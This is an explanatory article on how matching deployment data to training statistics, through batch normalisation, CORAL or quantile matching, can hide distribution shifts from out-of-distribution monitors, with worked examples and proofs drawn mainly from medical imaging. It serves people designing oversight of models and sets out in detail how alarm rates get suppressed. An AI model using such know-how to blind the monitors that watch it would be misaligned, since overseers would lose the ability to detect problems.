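# How matching deployment data to training statistics can hide shifts from safety monitors

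## Distribution shift, statistics matching and the monitors that watch for shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in deployment. One common remedy is statistics matching. Engineers record training statistics, such as the means, spreads, correlations or quantiles of the training data, and then transform the deployment data to match them. This often restores accuracy, but it can also weaken the model's safety checks, because many of them measure how far the deployment data differ from the training data.

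Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect 14 known conditions in chest X-rays. The radiology department starts using a new scanner, whose images are brighter than those in the training set. In the same week, patients arrive with a lung disease that did not exist when the developers collected their images. An engineer rescales the week's images so that their average brightness and contrast match the training statistics. This removes most of the scanner's effect, and the classifier recognises pneumonia about as well as it did before. But the new disease causes pale patches in the lungs, which also changed the week's averages, so the rescaling partly cancels the disease's effect too. An automatic check that uses only the rescaled images may now have less evidence of the new disease than it had before the rescaling.

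The hospital is hypothetical, but each part of the story has a real counterpart. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast-cancer model's decision threshold on one manufacturer's scanner, then ran the model on images from three others. They measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On one of the new scanners, matching the model's output scores to those from the original scanner raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, the index was around 0.6 both before and after matching. As for new diseases, Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital system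 in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 emerged.

Matching can also remove signs of disease from an image. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI image into another by making the output resemble a target collection. When that collection contained only healthy brains, the network removed tumours from the converted images. Cohen and colleagues called this a caricature. The description is fair, because they skewed the collection on purpose and a network that can redraw an image can change far more than a brightness correction can. The experiment is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary corrections cause it.

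### Three kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the shifts in that field into five types by cause. Three broader types are enough for thinking about monitors.

Changed appearance means the model receives the same kinds of cases it learned, but they look different because of a new scanner, a new tissue stain or snow on the road. Machine-learning papers usually call this covariate shift.

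Prevalence is the share of inputs that belong to a given class, so a change in prevalence is a change in the mix of known classes. These changes can be large. In the breast-imaging collections used in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, malignant masses made up 36 of 78 test cases from Duke, 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Prevalence would change sharply for a model moved between these collections, even if every scanner were identical. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that the model's owners would need to recalibrate its probabilities each time.

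Unknown-class inputs do not belong to any class the model learned to recognise. A model that can only classify images as cats or dogs, for example, cannot correctly label an image of an aeroplane.

Different kinds of shift often occur together. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed distorted images of known classes with similarly distorted images of unknown ones, and tested how well a simple measure of the model's uncertainty could separate the two. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, it sorted only 76% of images correctly when the known classes came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 67% with the larger and more varied ImageNet. One kind of shift can also look like another. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues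 (2024) point out that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does. If a mammography model suddenly reports more cancer, the cause could be a change in the scanner or a higher rate of cancer among the patients.

### Nuisance shift and relevant shift

A nuisance shift is a change that should not affect the decision, while a relevant shift is one that an overseer needs to know about. Whether a change is nuisance or relevant depends on what people use the system for, so we cannot determine it by computing statistics from the data.

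Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag an image when only its appearance has changed. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), early work on detecting unfamiliar inputs treated every such image as something to flag, but later researchers objected that a good model ought to cope with them. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) takes the later view and still counts a blurry dog as a dog. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, returns to the earlier view because hospitals often have too little data to make a model robust to a new scanner, and then it may be more useful to know that the scanner has changed. *ImageNet-OOD* also describes a middle position, called failure detection, in which a monitor should flag a changed image only if the model gets it wrong.

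Biologists face the same choice when they analyze gene-activity data. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) describes how some subtract the signature of cell division because it interferes with tracing how cells develop, while others keep it because it identifies multiplying cells.

### How a monitor turns features into an alarm

A monitor is an automatic check that scores inputs, features or outputs and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In an image classifier, the earlier layers of the network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ that add up to one.

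Four scores are common. The most direct is distance from the training data. In the widely used Mahalanobis version, engineers compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training set and a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how features vary around those averages. For a new input with features $z$ the score is

$$d(z) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

the distance to the nearest class, with extra weight on directions in which the training data hardly vary. The other three use the model's outputs:

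- One minus the largest class probability, which is high when the model favours no class strongly.
- Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and highest when it is spread evenly.
- Energy, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes as the log-sum-exp of the logits. With a minus sign in front, a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the energy, so energy retains some information that the probabilities lose.

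None of these methods tests whether an input belongs to a new class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Distance scores test whether features look unusual. Output scores test whether the model is uncertain which known class to choose, but a model can be confidently wrong about an input from a new class. Gutbrod and colleagues found an example in a classifier of surgical instruments. When it labelled images "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation, which used robotic instruments absent from its training data.

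Abstention uses the same mechanism. When the model's confidence falls below a threshold, it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Engineers usually set that threshold on data that resemble the training set, so anything that later changes the confidence scores also changes the share of cases that people see.

AUROC, one of the two main metrics for evaluating monitors, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive (here, an input from an unknown class) above a random negative, with ties counting half. Chance is 50%. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that didn't require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%.

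AUROC measures only ranking, but a deployed monitor runs at one threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its rules) and reports that some rank a family of attacks well overall but catch few of them at the strict threshold used in deployment. AUROC also stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. In the mammography study, Roschewitz and colleagues note that their correction left AUROC exactly as it was, though it more than doubled Youden's index on one scanner.

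The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or known inputs that the monitor wrongly flags. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold, and it directly affects how many alarms people have to review. Suppose 10,000 scans arrive, 20 of them showing the new disease, and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 5% and catches 16 of the 20. It will raise about 515 alarms, of which 499 are false. AUROC doesn't show this workload, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when unknown inputs are rare. But a monitor that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-positive rate, and a matching step that makes a monitor flag fewer inputs of every kind will improve the rate too. The false-positive rate should therefore be reported next to the share of unknown inputs caught.

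(Readers of the literature should also check definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets out two incompatible uses of "FPR95". Some papers mean the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones. Others mean the share of unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known ones pass.)

### Where matching happens and where the monitor reads

Data pass through a deployed classifier in a fixed order: image, internal layers, final features, logits and probabilities, monitor score, alarm. Engineers can insert a matching step at several points, and the point they choose determines which data stay unchanged.

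| Where matching acts | What it changes | What a monitor can still read unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Brightness, contrast or colour of the image | The original image, if someone keeps it |
| Normalisation layer inside the network | Mean and spread of internal activity, and everything computed from it | The image and the earlier layers |
| Final features | The features behind the logits | The image, the internal layers and a copy of the features from before the step |
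| Monitor score | The number that the alarm threshold applies to | Everything up to the raw score |

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean and divides by a spread, usually using values stored from training. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Some forms of it replace the stored values with ones from the current batch, the group of inputs that the model processes together. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) found that some adaptation methods raise accuracy on known classes but make unknown ones harder to reject.

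The effect is easiest to see in the last row. If an engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of training inputs exceed it, and then matches the quantiles of each week's monitor scores to the training quantiles, about 5% of every week's inputs will raise an alarm, whatever those inputs are. The oddest inputs still rank highest, but the alarm rate can no longer rise. Roschewitz and colleagues applied this kind of matching to a diagnostic score rather than a monitor score. They assumed that prevalence stays roughly the same, advised against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggested waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look into it.

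For any such pipeline, then, the central question is whether the monitor reads something that the matching step has already changed.

There is good evidence that a monitor's ability to detect shift depends on which part of the model it reads, even without any matching. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 final features and focused on five of the outputs, which leaves 1,019 directions in which the features can move without changing those five. When they artificially moved the features along such directions, a monitor of the features detected all six alterations and a monitor of the five logits detected none. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real scanner changes in mammography, comparing samples of 250 exams with a reference set. Tests on model outputs caught 25% of the changes, while tests on features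 from any trained network caught at least 80%. For changes in prevalence, tests on outputs did better, and tests on features caught fewer than half.

A monitor that runs before matching also reacts to nuisance shifts, which is an argument for matching first. Gutbrod and colleagues tested a classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease. The Mahalanobis distance separated ordinary scans from scans made with another scanner or MRI setting with an AUROC of 96.3%. For strokes, tumours and CT images, which the classifier was not meant to judge, the AUROC was 96.2%. Staff who get an equally strong alarm for a new scanner and for a stroke may well start to ignore it.

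Their best detector, which combines distances from several layers, did very well on a tumour type that came with a different scanner and laboratory, and much worse on one from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. Apparently much of its ability to detect new diseases came from detecting new equipment. If so, even a harmless correction for equipment would make it miss more new diseases.

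Genomics has dealt with a version of this problem for about two decades. Laboratories process samples in batches, and differences between groups of samples caused by how they were processed are called batch effects. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists reagents, experimenters, protocols and measuring platforms among the causes. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2016) defines a batch effect as any systematic difference that does not come from the biological signal "of interest", so this definition also depends on the purpose of the study. Genomics researchers have routinely corrected batch effects and argued in public about what the corrections destroyed. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*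 (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016) states that removing batch effects will also remove some biology, and presents a method built to limit that risk. Laboratories can run identical blood samples in two batches and see what differs, a check that most AI deployments lack. Even so, *Revisiting batch effect correction* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-defined.

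## What matching the mean and spread of a batch removes

The simplest matching step uses two numbers from the batch and two from training. Take a batch of measurements $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a single quantity, such as an image's brightness, one feature inside a network or a monitor's score. The engineer computes the batch mean $m$ and the batch standard deviation $s$, and converts each measurement to

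$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s}.$$

These values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the batch contained. Multiplying by the training standard deviation $\sigma$ and adding the training mean $\mu$ puts them on the training scale:

$$x_i' = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{x_i - m}{s}.$$

The matched batch now has exactly the mean and spread of the training data.

### The same step inside a network

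Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which apply this step to every feature, then multiply by a learned number $\gamma$ and add a learned number $\beta$. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. In ordinary deployment, the layer uses values stored from training, so a brighter scanner shifts the features that later layers receive.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed replacing the stored values with statistics of the deployment data. In their method, adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), the engineer runs the deployment images through the network, computes the mean $\mu_j^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j^t$ of each neuron $j$, and sets the layer's output to

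$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu_j^t}{\sigma_j^t} + \beta_j.$$

The weights stay the same, and no labels are needed. On any dataset, the output of neuron $j$ now has mean $\beta_j$ and spread $|\gamma_j|$, so these two learned numbers correspond to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ above.

AdaBN rests on the hypothesis that a network's weights hold what it has learned about classes, while its normalisation statistics hold what is peculiar to a dataset. To test the part about statistics, Li, Wang and colleagues took photographs of the same classes from two sources, the Caltech-256 collection and Bing image search. They recorded the mean and variance of every neuron in a layer for batches of 64 images. A linear classifier given only those numbers identified the source of a batch almost perfectly. This supports AdaBN, but it also shows that the same numbers would make an excellent shift detector. AdaBN replaces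 them with constants, so this evidence of a shift is lost unless someone logs $\mu_j^t$ and $\sigma_j^t$ before the layer normalises the batch.

The gains in accuracy range from small to very large. On Office-31, a benchmark of office objects photographed in three settings, AdaBN raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. The gains are much larger on artificially damaged images. *CAFA* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested re-estimated statistics on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage, and average error fell from 29.1% to 15.6%. Error fell from 48.7% to 17.3% for random noise, but rose from 7.0% to 8.6% for changed brightness, which the unadapted network already handled well.

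### Matching correlations and quantiles

Matching means and spreads treats each feature separately. Two datasets can agree on both and still differ, for example if two features rise together in training but move in opposite directions in deployment. Correlation alignment (CORAL), which Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, introduced, deals with this using the covariance matrix, a table of how every pair of features varies together. Its steps are short:

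1. Normalise the features, then compute the covariance matrix $C_S$ of the training features and $C_T$ of the deployment features.
2. Multiply the training features by $C_S^{-1/2}$. This removes their correlations and is known as whitening.
3. Multiply the result by $C_T^{1/2}$, which gives the training features the correlations of the deployment data (re-colouring).
4. Train a classifier on the transformed training features, with the original labels.

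CORAL therefore moves the training data towards the deployment data and leaves the deployment features unchanged, apart from the initial normalisation. This direction is better for monitoring, since the deployment features can still be compared with a copy of the original training features. Sun and colleagues also considered whitening the deployment data and re-colouring it with the training covariance, but reported that moving the training data performs better.

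The reverse direction has a drastic effect on one kind of monitor. Suppose an engineer matches the deployment features exactly to the training mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a monitor averages the squared Mahalanobis distance from $\mu$ over the batch. With $D$ features, that average always equals $D$. A monitor of 1,000 features would report 1,000 for a batch of ordinary X-rays and 1,000 for a batch of holiday photographs. (In practice CORAL adds a small constant to the covariances for numerical stability, so the match is only approximate.)

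Quantile matching goes further for a single feature or score. It replaces each value with the training value of the same rank, so the batch median becomes the training median and the batch's 99th percentile becomes the training 99th percentile. If $F_B(x)$ is the share of the batch at or below $x$, and $F_S$ is the same function for the training data, then

$$x' = F_S^{-1}\big(F_B(x)\big).$$

| Matching step | What it forces to equal training | What can still differ |
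|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | Mean and standard deviation of each feature | Correlations; the shape of each distribution |
| Mean and covariance | The same, plus the correlation of every pair of features | Shape, such as skew or separate clusters |
| Quantiles, feature by feature | The whole distribution of each feature | Relations between features |

### Changes that the whole batch shares

Suppose a new scanner multiplies every measurement in the batch by a positive number $a$ and adds $c$. The batch mean becomes $am + c$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so

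$$z_i = \frac{(a x_i + c) - (a m + c)}{a s} = \frac{x_i - m}{s}.$$

Both $a$ and $c$ have cancelled, so any shift or rescaling that all the inputs share disappears, whatever its size or cause. The formula removes a shift caused by a new disease just as thoroughly as an equal shift caused by a scanner.

Differences within the batch survive, but with a new scale:

$$x_i' - x_j' = \frac{\sigma}{s}\,(x_i - x_j).$$

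Matching the mean and spread does not change how the inputs in a batch rank. But if unusual inputs have increased the batch's spread $s$, matching shrinks the gap between them and the rest. Quantile matching preserves even less, because it keeps only the ranks.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for known inputs and 4 for unknown-class inputs. The monitor flags any input that scores above 3. Without matching, it flags 84% of unknown-class inputs, since 3 is one standard deviation below their mean, and 0.13% of known inputs.

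Now match each batch to the training mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Let $p$ be the share of unknown inputs, and let the batch be large enough for random variation in its statistics not to matter. The batch mean is

$$m = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 4 = 4p.$$

The variance has two parts: 1 from the variation within each group, and $p(1-p)\cdot 4^2$ from the gap between the groups. So

$$s = \sqrt{1 + 16\,p(1-p)}.$$

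The monitor raises an alarm when $(x - 4p)/s > 3$, which on the original scale means when $x$ exceeds

$$t = 4p + 3s.$$

The share of unknown inputs above $t$ is $\Phi(4 - t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $p = 0.10$, the mean is 0.4, the variance is $1 + 16 \times 0.09 = 2.44$ and the standard deviation is 1.56. This gives $t = 0.4 + 4.69 = 5.09$, so the share is $\Phi(-1.09)$, or about 14%.

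| Unknown share of batch | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Threshold on the original scale | Unknown inputs flagged | Number caught in a batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.08 | 3.27 | 77% | 77 of 100 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 1.33 | 4.18 | 43% | 214 of 500 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.56 | 5.09 | 14% | 139 of 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.24 | 8.71 | About 1 in 800,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 0.1% | About 13 of 10,000 |

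The last column may matter most to someone watching a dashboard. With matching, alarms fall from 214 to 139 when unknown inputs double from 5% to 10% of the batch. Without it, they would have doubled from 421 to 841.

Most of the loss in mixed batches comes from dividing by the spread. If the engineer had only subtracted the mean, the monitor would still flag 73% of unknown inputs when they made up 10% of the batch. When the whole batch is unknown, the spread is back to 1, so subtracting the mean causes all of the loss. The monitor then flags only 0.1% of the inputs, which is its false-positive rate for known inputs, because the matched batch has the same distribution as a batch of known inputs. No monitor that uses only the matched scores can distinguish the two batches.

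Making the unknown inputs more extreme doesn't solve the problem either. If their mean is $d$ instead of 4, their average score after matching is $d(1-p)/\sqrt{1 + d^2 p(1-p)}$. As $d$ grows, this average approaches a ceiling of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is exactly 3 when $p$ is 10%. At that share, the monitor misses more than half of the unknown inputs no matter how extreme they are. At higher shares, the monitor can flag fewer of them as they become more extreme. With 20% unknown inputs, moving their mean from 4 to 10 lowers the fraction of them flagged from 0.7% to less than 1 in 100,000.

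Small batches have a similar ceiling. In a batch of $n$ inputs, no $z_i$ can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, so a batch of ten or fewer can never set off an alarm with a threshold above 3.

AUROC does not reflect any of this because it depends only on ranking. It is 99.8% before and after matching in each of the mixed batches in the table. Lowering the threshold can restore detection, but the right threshold depends on how many unknown inputs are in the batch, which the monitor was supposed to help find out. At a 10% share, a threshold of 1.66 on the matched scores would catch 84% of unknown inputs again. In a batch with no unknown inputs, the same threshold would flag 4.8% of inputs, compared with 0.13% originally.

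Quantile matching hurts detection even more because it fixes the alarm rate, here at 0.13% of every batch. Even if every alarm is for an unknown input, the monitor catches only 1.3% of unknown inputs when they make up 10% of the batch, and 13% when they make up 1%.

### What matching gains on the same numbers

Matching can prevent many false alarms. In the same example, suppose every input is known but a new scanner adds 2 to all the scores. Without matching, the share of inputs above the threshold rises from 0.13% to 16%, or from 13 false alarms to nearly 1,600 in a batch of 10,000. Matching subtracts the 2 and restores the original rate.

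If 1% of the inputs in that batch are unknown, staff without matching receive about 1,570 false alarms along with nearly all of the 100 unknown inputs. With matching, they receive about 5 false alarms and 77 unknown inputs. Most hospitals would surely choose matching here, and they would be right to. But the case for matching weakens quickly as the share of unknown inputs rises, and a team that chose matching in a week with few unknown inputs may not know when the share has risen.

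A scanner that adds 4 to every known input produces the same distribution of scores as a batch made up entirely of unknown inputs. The monitor raises an alarm in both cases without matching and in neither case with it. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the batch of scores, such as a record that the scanner changed.

### Detectors designed around the batch

The example assumes a monitor built for training statistics. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, instead built a detector that uses the batch as its reference. If most of a batch is normal, normalising puts the normal inputs near zero and leaves the rare ones far away. Their simplest version scores an input by summing its squared $z$-values over all features. The detector is "zero-shot" in the sense that it needs no examples of what is normal in the new setting.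 Given a batch of geese containing one lion, it should flag the lion even if the training data included neither animal.

Making this work in a deep network required training it on many small tasks. In each task, about 80% of the images came from one class and the rest from other classes. The training objective rewarded the network for placing the majority near a fixed centre and the minority far from it. Because an image that was normal in one task could be an anomaly in another, the network could not memorise which images were normal and had to rely on batch normalisation.

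The results were good for 2023. On noisy images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one version reached an AUROC of 87.7% when 1% of the images were anomalies and 85.6% when 20% were. On scans of body organs, another version scored 81.1% with 1% anomalies and 78.3% with 10%. The hardest test used network traffic, with training data from 2006 to 2010 and test data from 2014 to 2015. The method scored about 62%, while all ten conventional detectors fell below chance. Li, Qiu and colleagues attributed this to attackers learning to make their traffic resemble normal traffic.

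Batch statistics alone did not achieve this. With a standard pretrained network without the special training, the score on the noisy CIFAR-100 images at 1% anomalies was 75.6% using the stored training statistics and 62.5% using batch statistics. On the organ scans, both gave about 54%. So switching an existing model to batch statistics can weaken anomaly detection in the same setting where a purpose-built detector does well.

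The method also explicitly assumes that normal inputs form the majority of each batch. Li, Qiu and colleagues defend this assumption with a bound. If a share $p$ of all data is anomalous, the chance that anomalies make up at least half of a random batch of size $B$ is at most $\exp(-2B(0.5-p)^2)$. With 20% anomalies and batches of 60, that is below 1 in 40,000. But the bound requires each input to be anomalous independently of the others. Independence fails in cases where an overseer would most want an alarm, such as a ward where patients infect one another or a burst of harmful requests from a single campaign.

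The published results are AUROCs, so it is also hard to tell how the detector would behave at a fixed threshold. In the worked example, AUROC stays at 99.8% while the share of unknown inputs flagged falls from 77% to almost zero. A similar fall could happen here even if AUROC is stable as the share of anomalies rises from 1% to 20%.

Later detectors score higher but still depend on the batch. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of manufacturing defects, the 2023 method had an image-level AUROC of 85.8%. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) lists 97.8% for MuSc, a 2024 method, and 96.6% for its own method. These methods take features from large pretrained networks and look for image patches that have no close counterpart elsewhere in the batch, or that do not fit its main patterns of variation. A defect that recurs across the batch can therefore go undetected. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly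 Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) calls such cases "consistent anomalies". Similar defects become each other's nearest neighbours, so their anomaly scores drop. The paper points to a remedy, CoDeGraph, which looks for groups of images that share a suspicious pattern and excludes the suspect patches from the comparison.

Batch size also affects these methods. In *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026), the AUROC for identifying abnormal patients stayed above 95.9% when 180 brain scans were split into batches of 30. With batches of 15, average precision at locating the abnormal tissue fell from 34.3% to 21.3%.

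Lendering and colleagues also tested their method with one image known to be normal for each type of object, plus rotated copies of it, instead of the unlabelled batch. The AUROC was 97.1% on MVTec AD, slightly better than with the whole test set. On a second benchmark it was 93.2%, compared with 94.1% for the whole test set. The single image worked about as well as the entire batch, and new defects arriving together cannot alter that image.

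### Perfect statistics with every answer wrong

Better design can reduce the problem of unknown inputs contaminating the batch. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) separate the images that look known from those that don't, then use only the known-looking images to learn a correction that brings the mean and spread of the features back towards the training values. They also recognise that a batch's statistics depend on its contents as well as on the camera. If a batch contains only dogs and cats, forcing its mean to equal that of a training set with many more classes would distort the features, so they add a penalty for changing how similar the images are to one another.

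Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Alignment*, prove that a model can meet both conditions perfectly and still get everything wrong, even if every input belongs to a known class. Their counterexample has four classes and two features. The classifier compares an image's features with the training features of each class (by taking the dot product) and picks the class with the highest result. Now suppose that some corruption reverses the sign of every feature. With class names added for illustration:

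| True class | Features in training | Features in deployment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Dog |
| Dog | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | Cat |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Ship |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Car |

Each feature takes the values 1, −1, 0 and 0 both before and after the change, so its mean stays at 0 and its variance at one half. Reversing the signs of two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so all the pairwise similarities stay the same too. A matching method would therefore make no correction, even though every prediction is wrong.

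Matching more than the mean and spread would not help. If the four classes are equally common, the deployment features are the same set of points as the training features, so their covariances and quantiles also agree. The usual monitor scores stay the same too. Every image's features exactly match the training features of some class, so the distance to the nearest class is zero. The largest class probability stays at 53%, and entropy and energy do not change. Perfect matching therefore does not show whether the features still mean what they meant in training. Checking that requires information about individual inputs, such as a few correct labels.

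Real corruption is unlikely to reverse every feature this neatly, and matching usually helps. In tests that mixed four kinds of image damage, Bian and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 38.5% for the unadapted model and 54.1% for the method of Yang and colleagues. But milder versions of the same failure have been measured in real networks. When Jung and colleagues aligned the overall mean and covariance of the features without regard to class, images moved closer to the other classes as well as their own, and accuracy fell as adaptation went on.

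Bian and colleagues also checked individual images while the method of Yang and colleagues was running. At all 27 points they examined, the update had brought the feature statistics closer to those of training. In 51.9% of 865 records of known-class images, the correct class's score fell relative to the scores of competing classes after the update.

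## Why matching goes wrong when the mix of cases has changed

If prevalence differs between training and deployment, perfect matching forces a classifier to make mistakes. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which half of the training images show dogs, but only a quarter of the deployment images do. The rest show cats. Suppose a method makes the distribution of features identical in the two sets, and a classifier labels every training image correctly. It labels half of the training images "dog", so it must do the same in deployment. At least a quarter of the deployment images are therefore cats labeled "dog", and accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

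### A short proof

The argument works for any two-class task. Let $\pi_S$ be the share of positives (cases the classifier should flag) in training, and $\pi_T$ their share in deployment. Suppose that, after matching, both populations have the same distribution of features, and that the classifier uses only those features.

1. The classifier applies one rule to two identical distributions, so it flags the same share $q$ of each population.
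2. In either population, $q - \pi$ equals the share of false positives minus the share of missed positives. The error rate $e$ is the sum of those two shares. A sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as their difference, so $e \ge |q - \pi|$.
3. Adding the two populations gives

$$e_S + e_T \;\ge\; |q - \pi_S| + |q - \pi_T| \;\ge\; |\pi_S - \pi_T|.$$

With 10% positives in training and 50% in deployment, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The choice of $q$ only determines where the errors fall:

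| Share flagged in both populations | Minimum error in training | Minimum error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

Developers have labels only for the training data, so they will usually end up near the first row. If 5,000 of 10,000 deployment cases are positive, the classifier in that row flags only 1,000 cases and so misses at least 4,000 positives. A bigger network or more data would not help, since the proof holds however the classifier works. Without matching, a classifier could in principle be right about every case in both populations.

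Matching is rarely perfect in practice. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two populations in the share of cases that fall in any one region of feature space. The flagged shares can then differ by up to $\delta$, and the errors add up to at least $|\pi_S - \pi_T| - \delta$. A closer match makes $\delta$ smaller, which raises this minimum. Matching only the mean and spread can leave $\delta$ large enough to avoid the problem, and in the earlier batch-mixture example it preserved the ranking of inputs.

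The proof also shows that, to make the distributions equal, the method has to give some deployment positives the features of training negatives. A monitor that measures distance from the training data will not flag those positives as unusual.

### The bound of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result:

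$$e_S + e_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

Here $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the distributions of true labels in training and deployment, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the distributions of features. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. To compute it for distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their average $M = (P+Q)/2$ and then

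$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2 \tfrac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2 \tfrac{Q}{M}}.$$

The bound holds if the labels differ at least as much as the features do, so that the bracket is not negative. The same classifier must be used on both populations and rely only on the features. The original proof also assumes two classes and labels that the input fully determines. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the proof to any number of classes. A corollary by Zhao and colleagues shows that the bound still applies when the deployment data is transformed separately from the training data.

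For 10% and 50% positives, the distance between the labels is 0.383. By this bound, the errors add up to at least 7 percentage points when the features match perfectly. This is much weaker than the 40 points from the short proof, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest.

They give an example in which matching is disastrous even though one rule classifies both populations perfectly. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right every time. Matching the two means would slide both populations onto the range from 0 to 1, with the training positives in the upper half and the deployment positives in the lower half. Every classifier would then be wrong about each point in exactly one population.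 Its error rates in the two populations would add up to 100%, even though half the cases are positive in both, much as in the earlier example with reversed features.

### What happens in practice

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions with domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), in which one network produces features and a second is trained to predict whether they came from training or deployment data. The first network is trained to classify the labelled data correctly and to produce features that the second misclassifies. On pairs of handwritten-digit and street-number datasets, accuracy on the deployment digits rose in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but other kinds of overtraining could produce the same curve.

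Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on artificial data, with 50% positives in training and 90% in deployment. A classifier without adaptation scored 89.4% on the deployment data, and DANN scored 59.1%. By the short proof, a classifier that is perfect in training can reach at most 60% after perfect matching, so DANN was close to that limit. When prevalence was 50% in both populations, every adaptation method they tried scored above 99%, so the change in prevalence made matching harmful.

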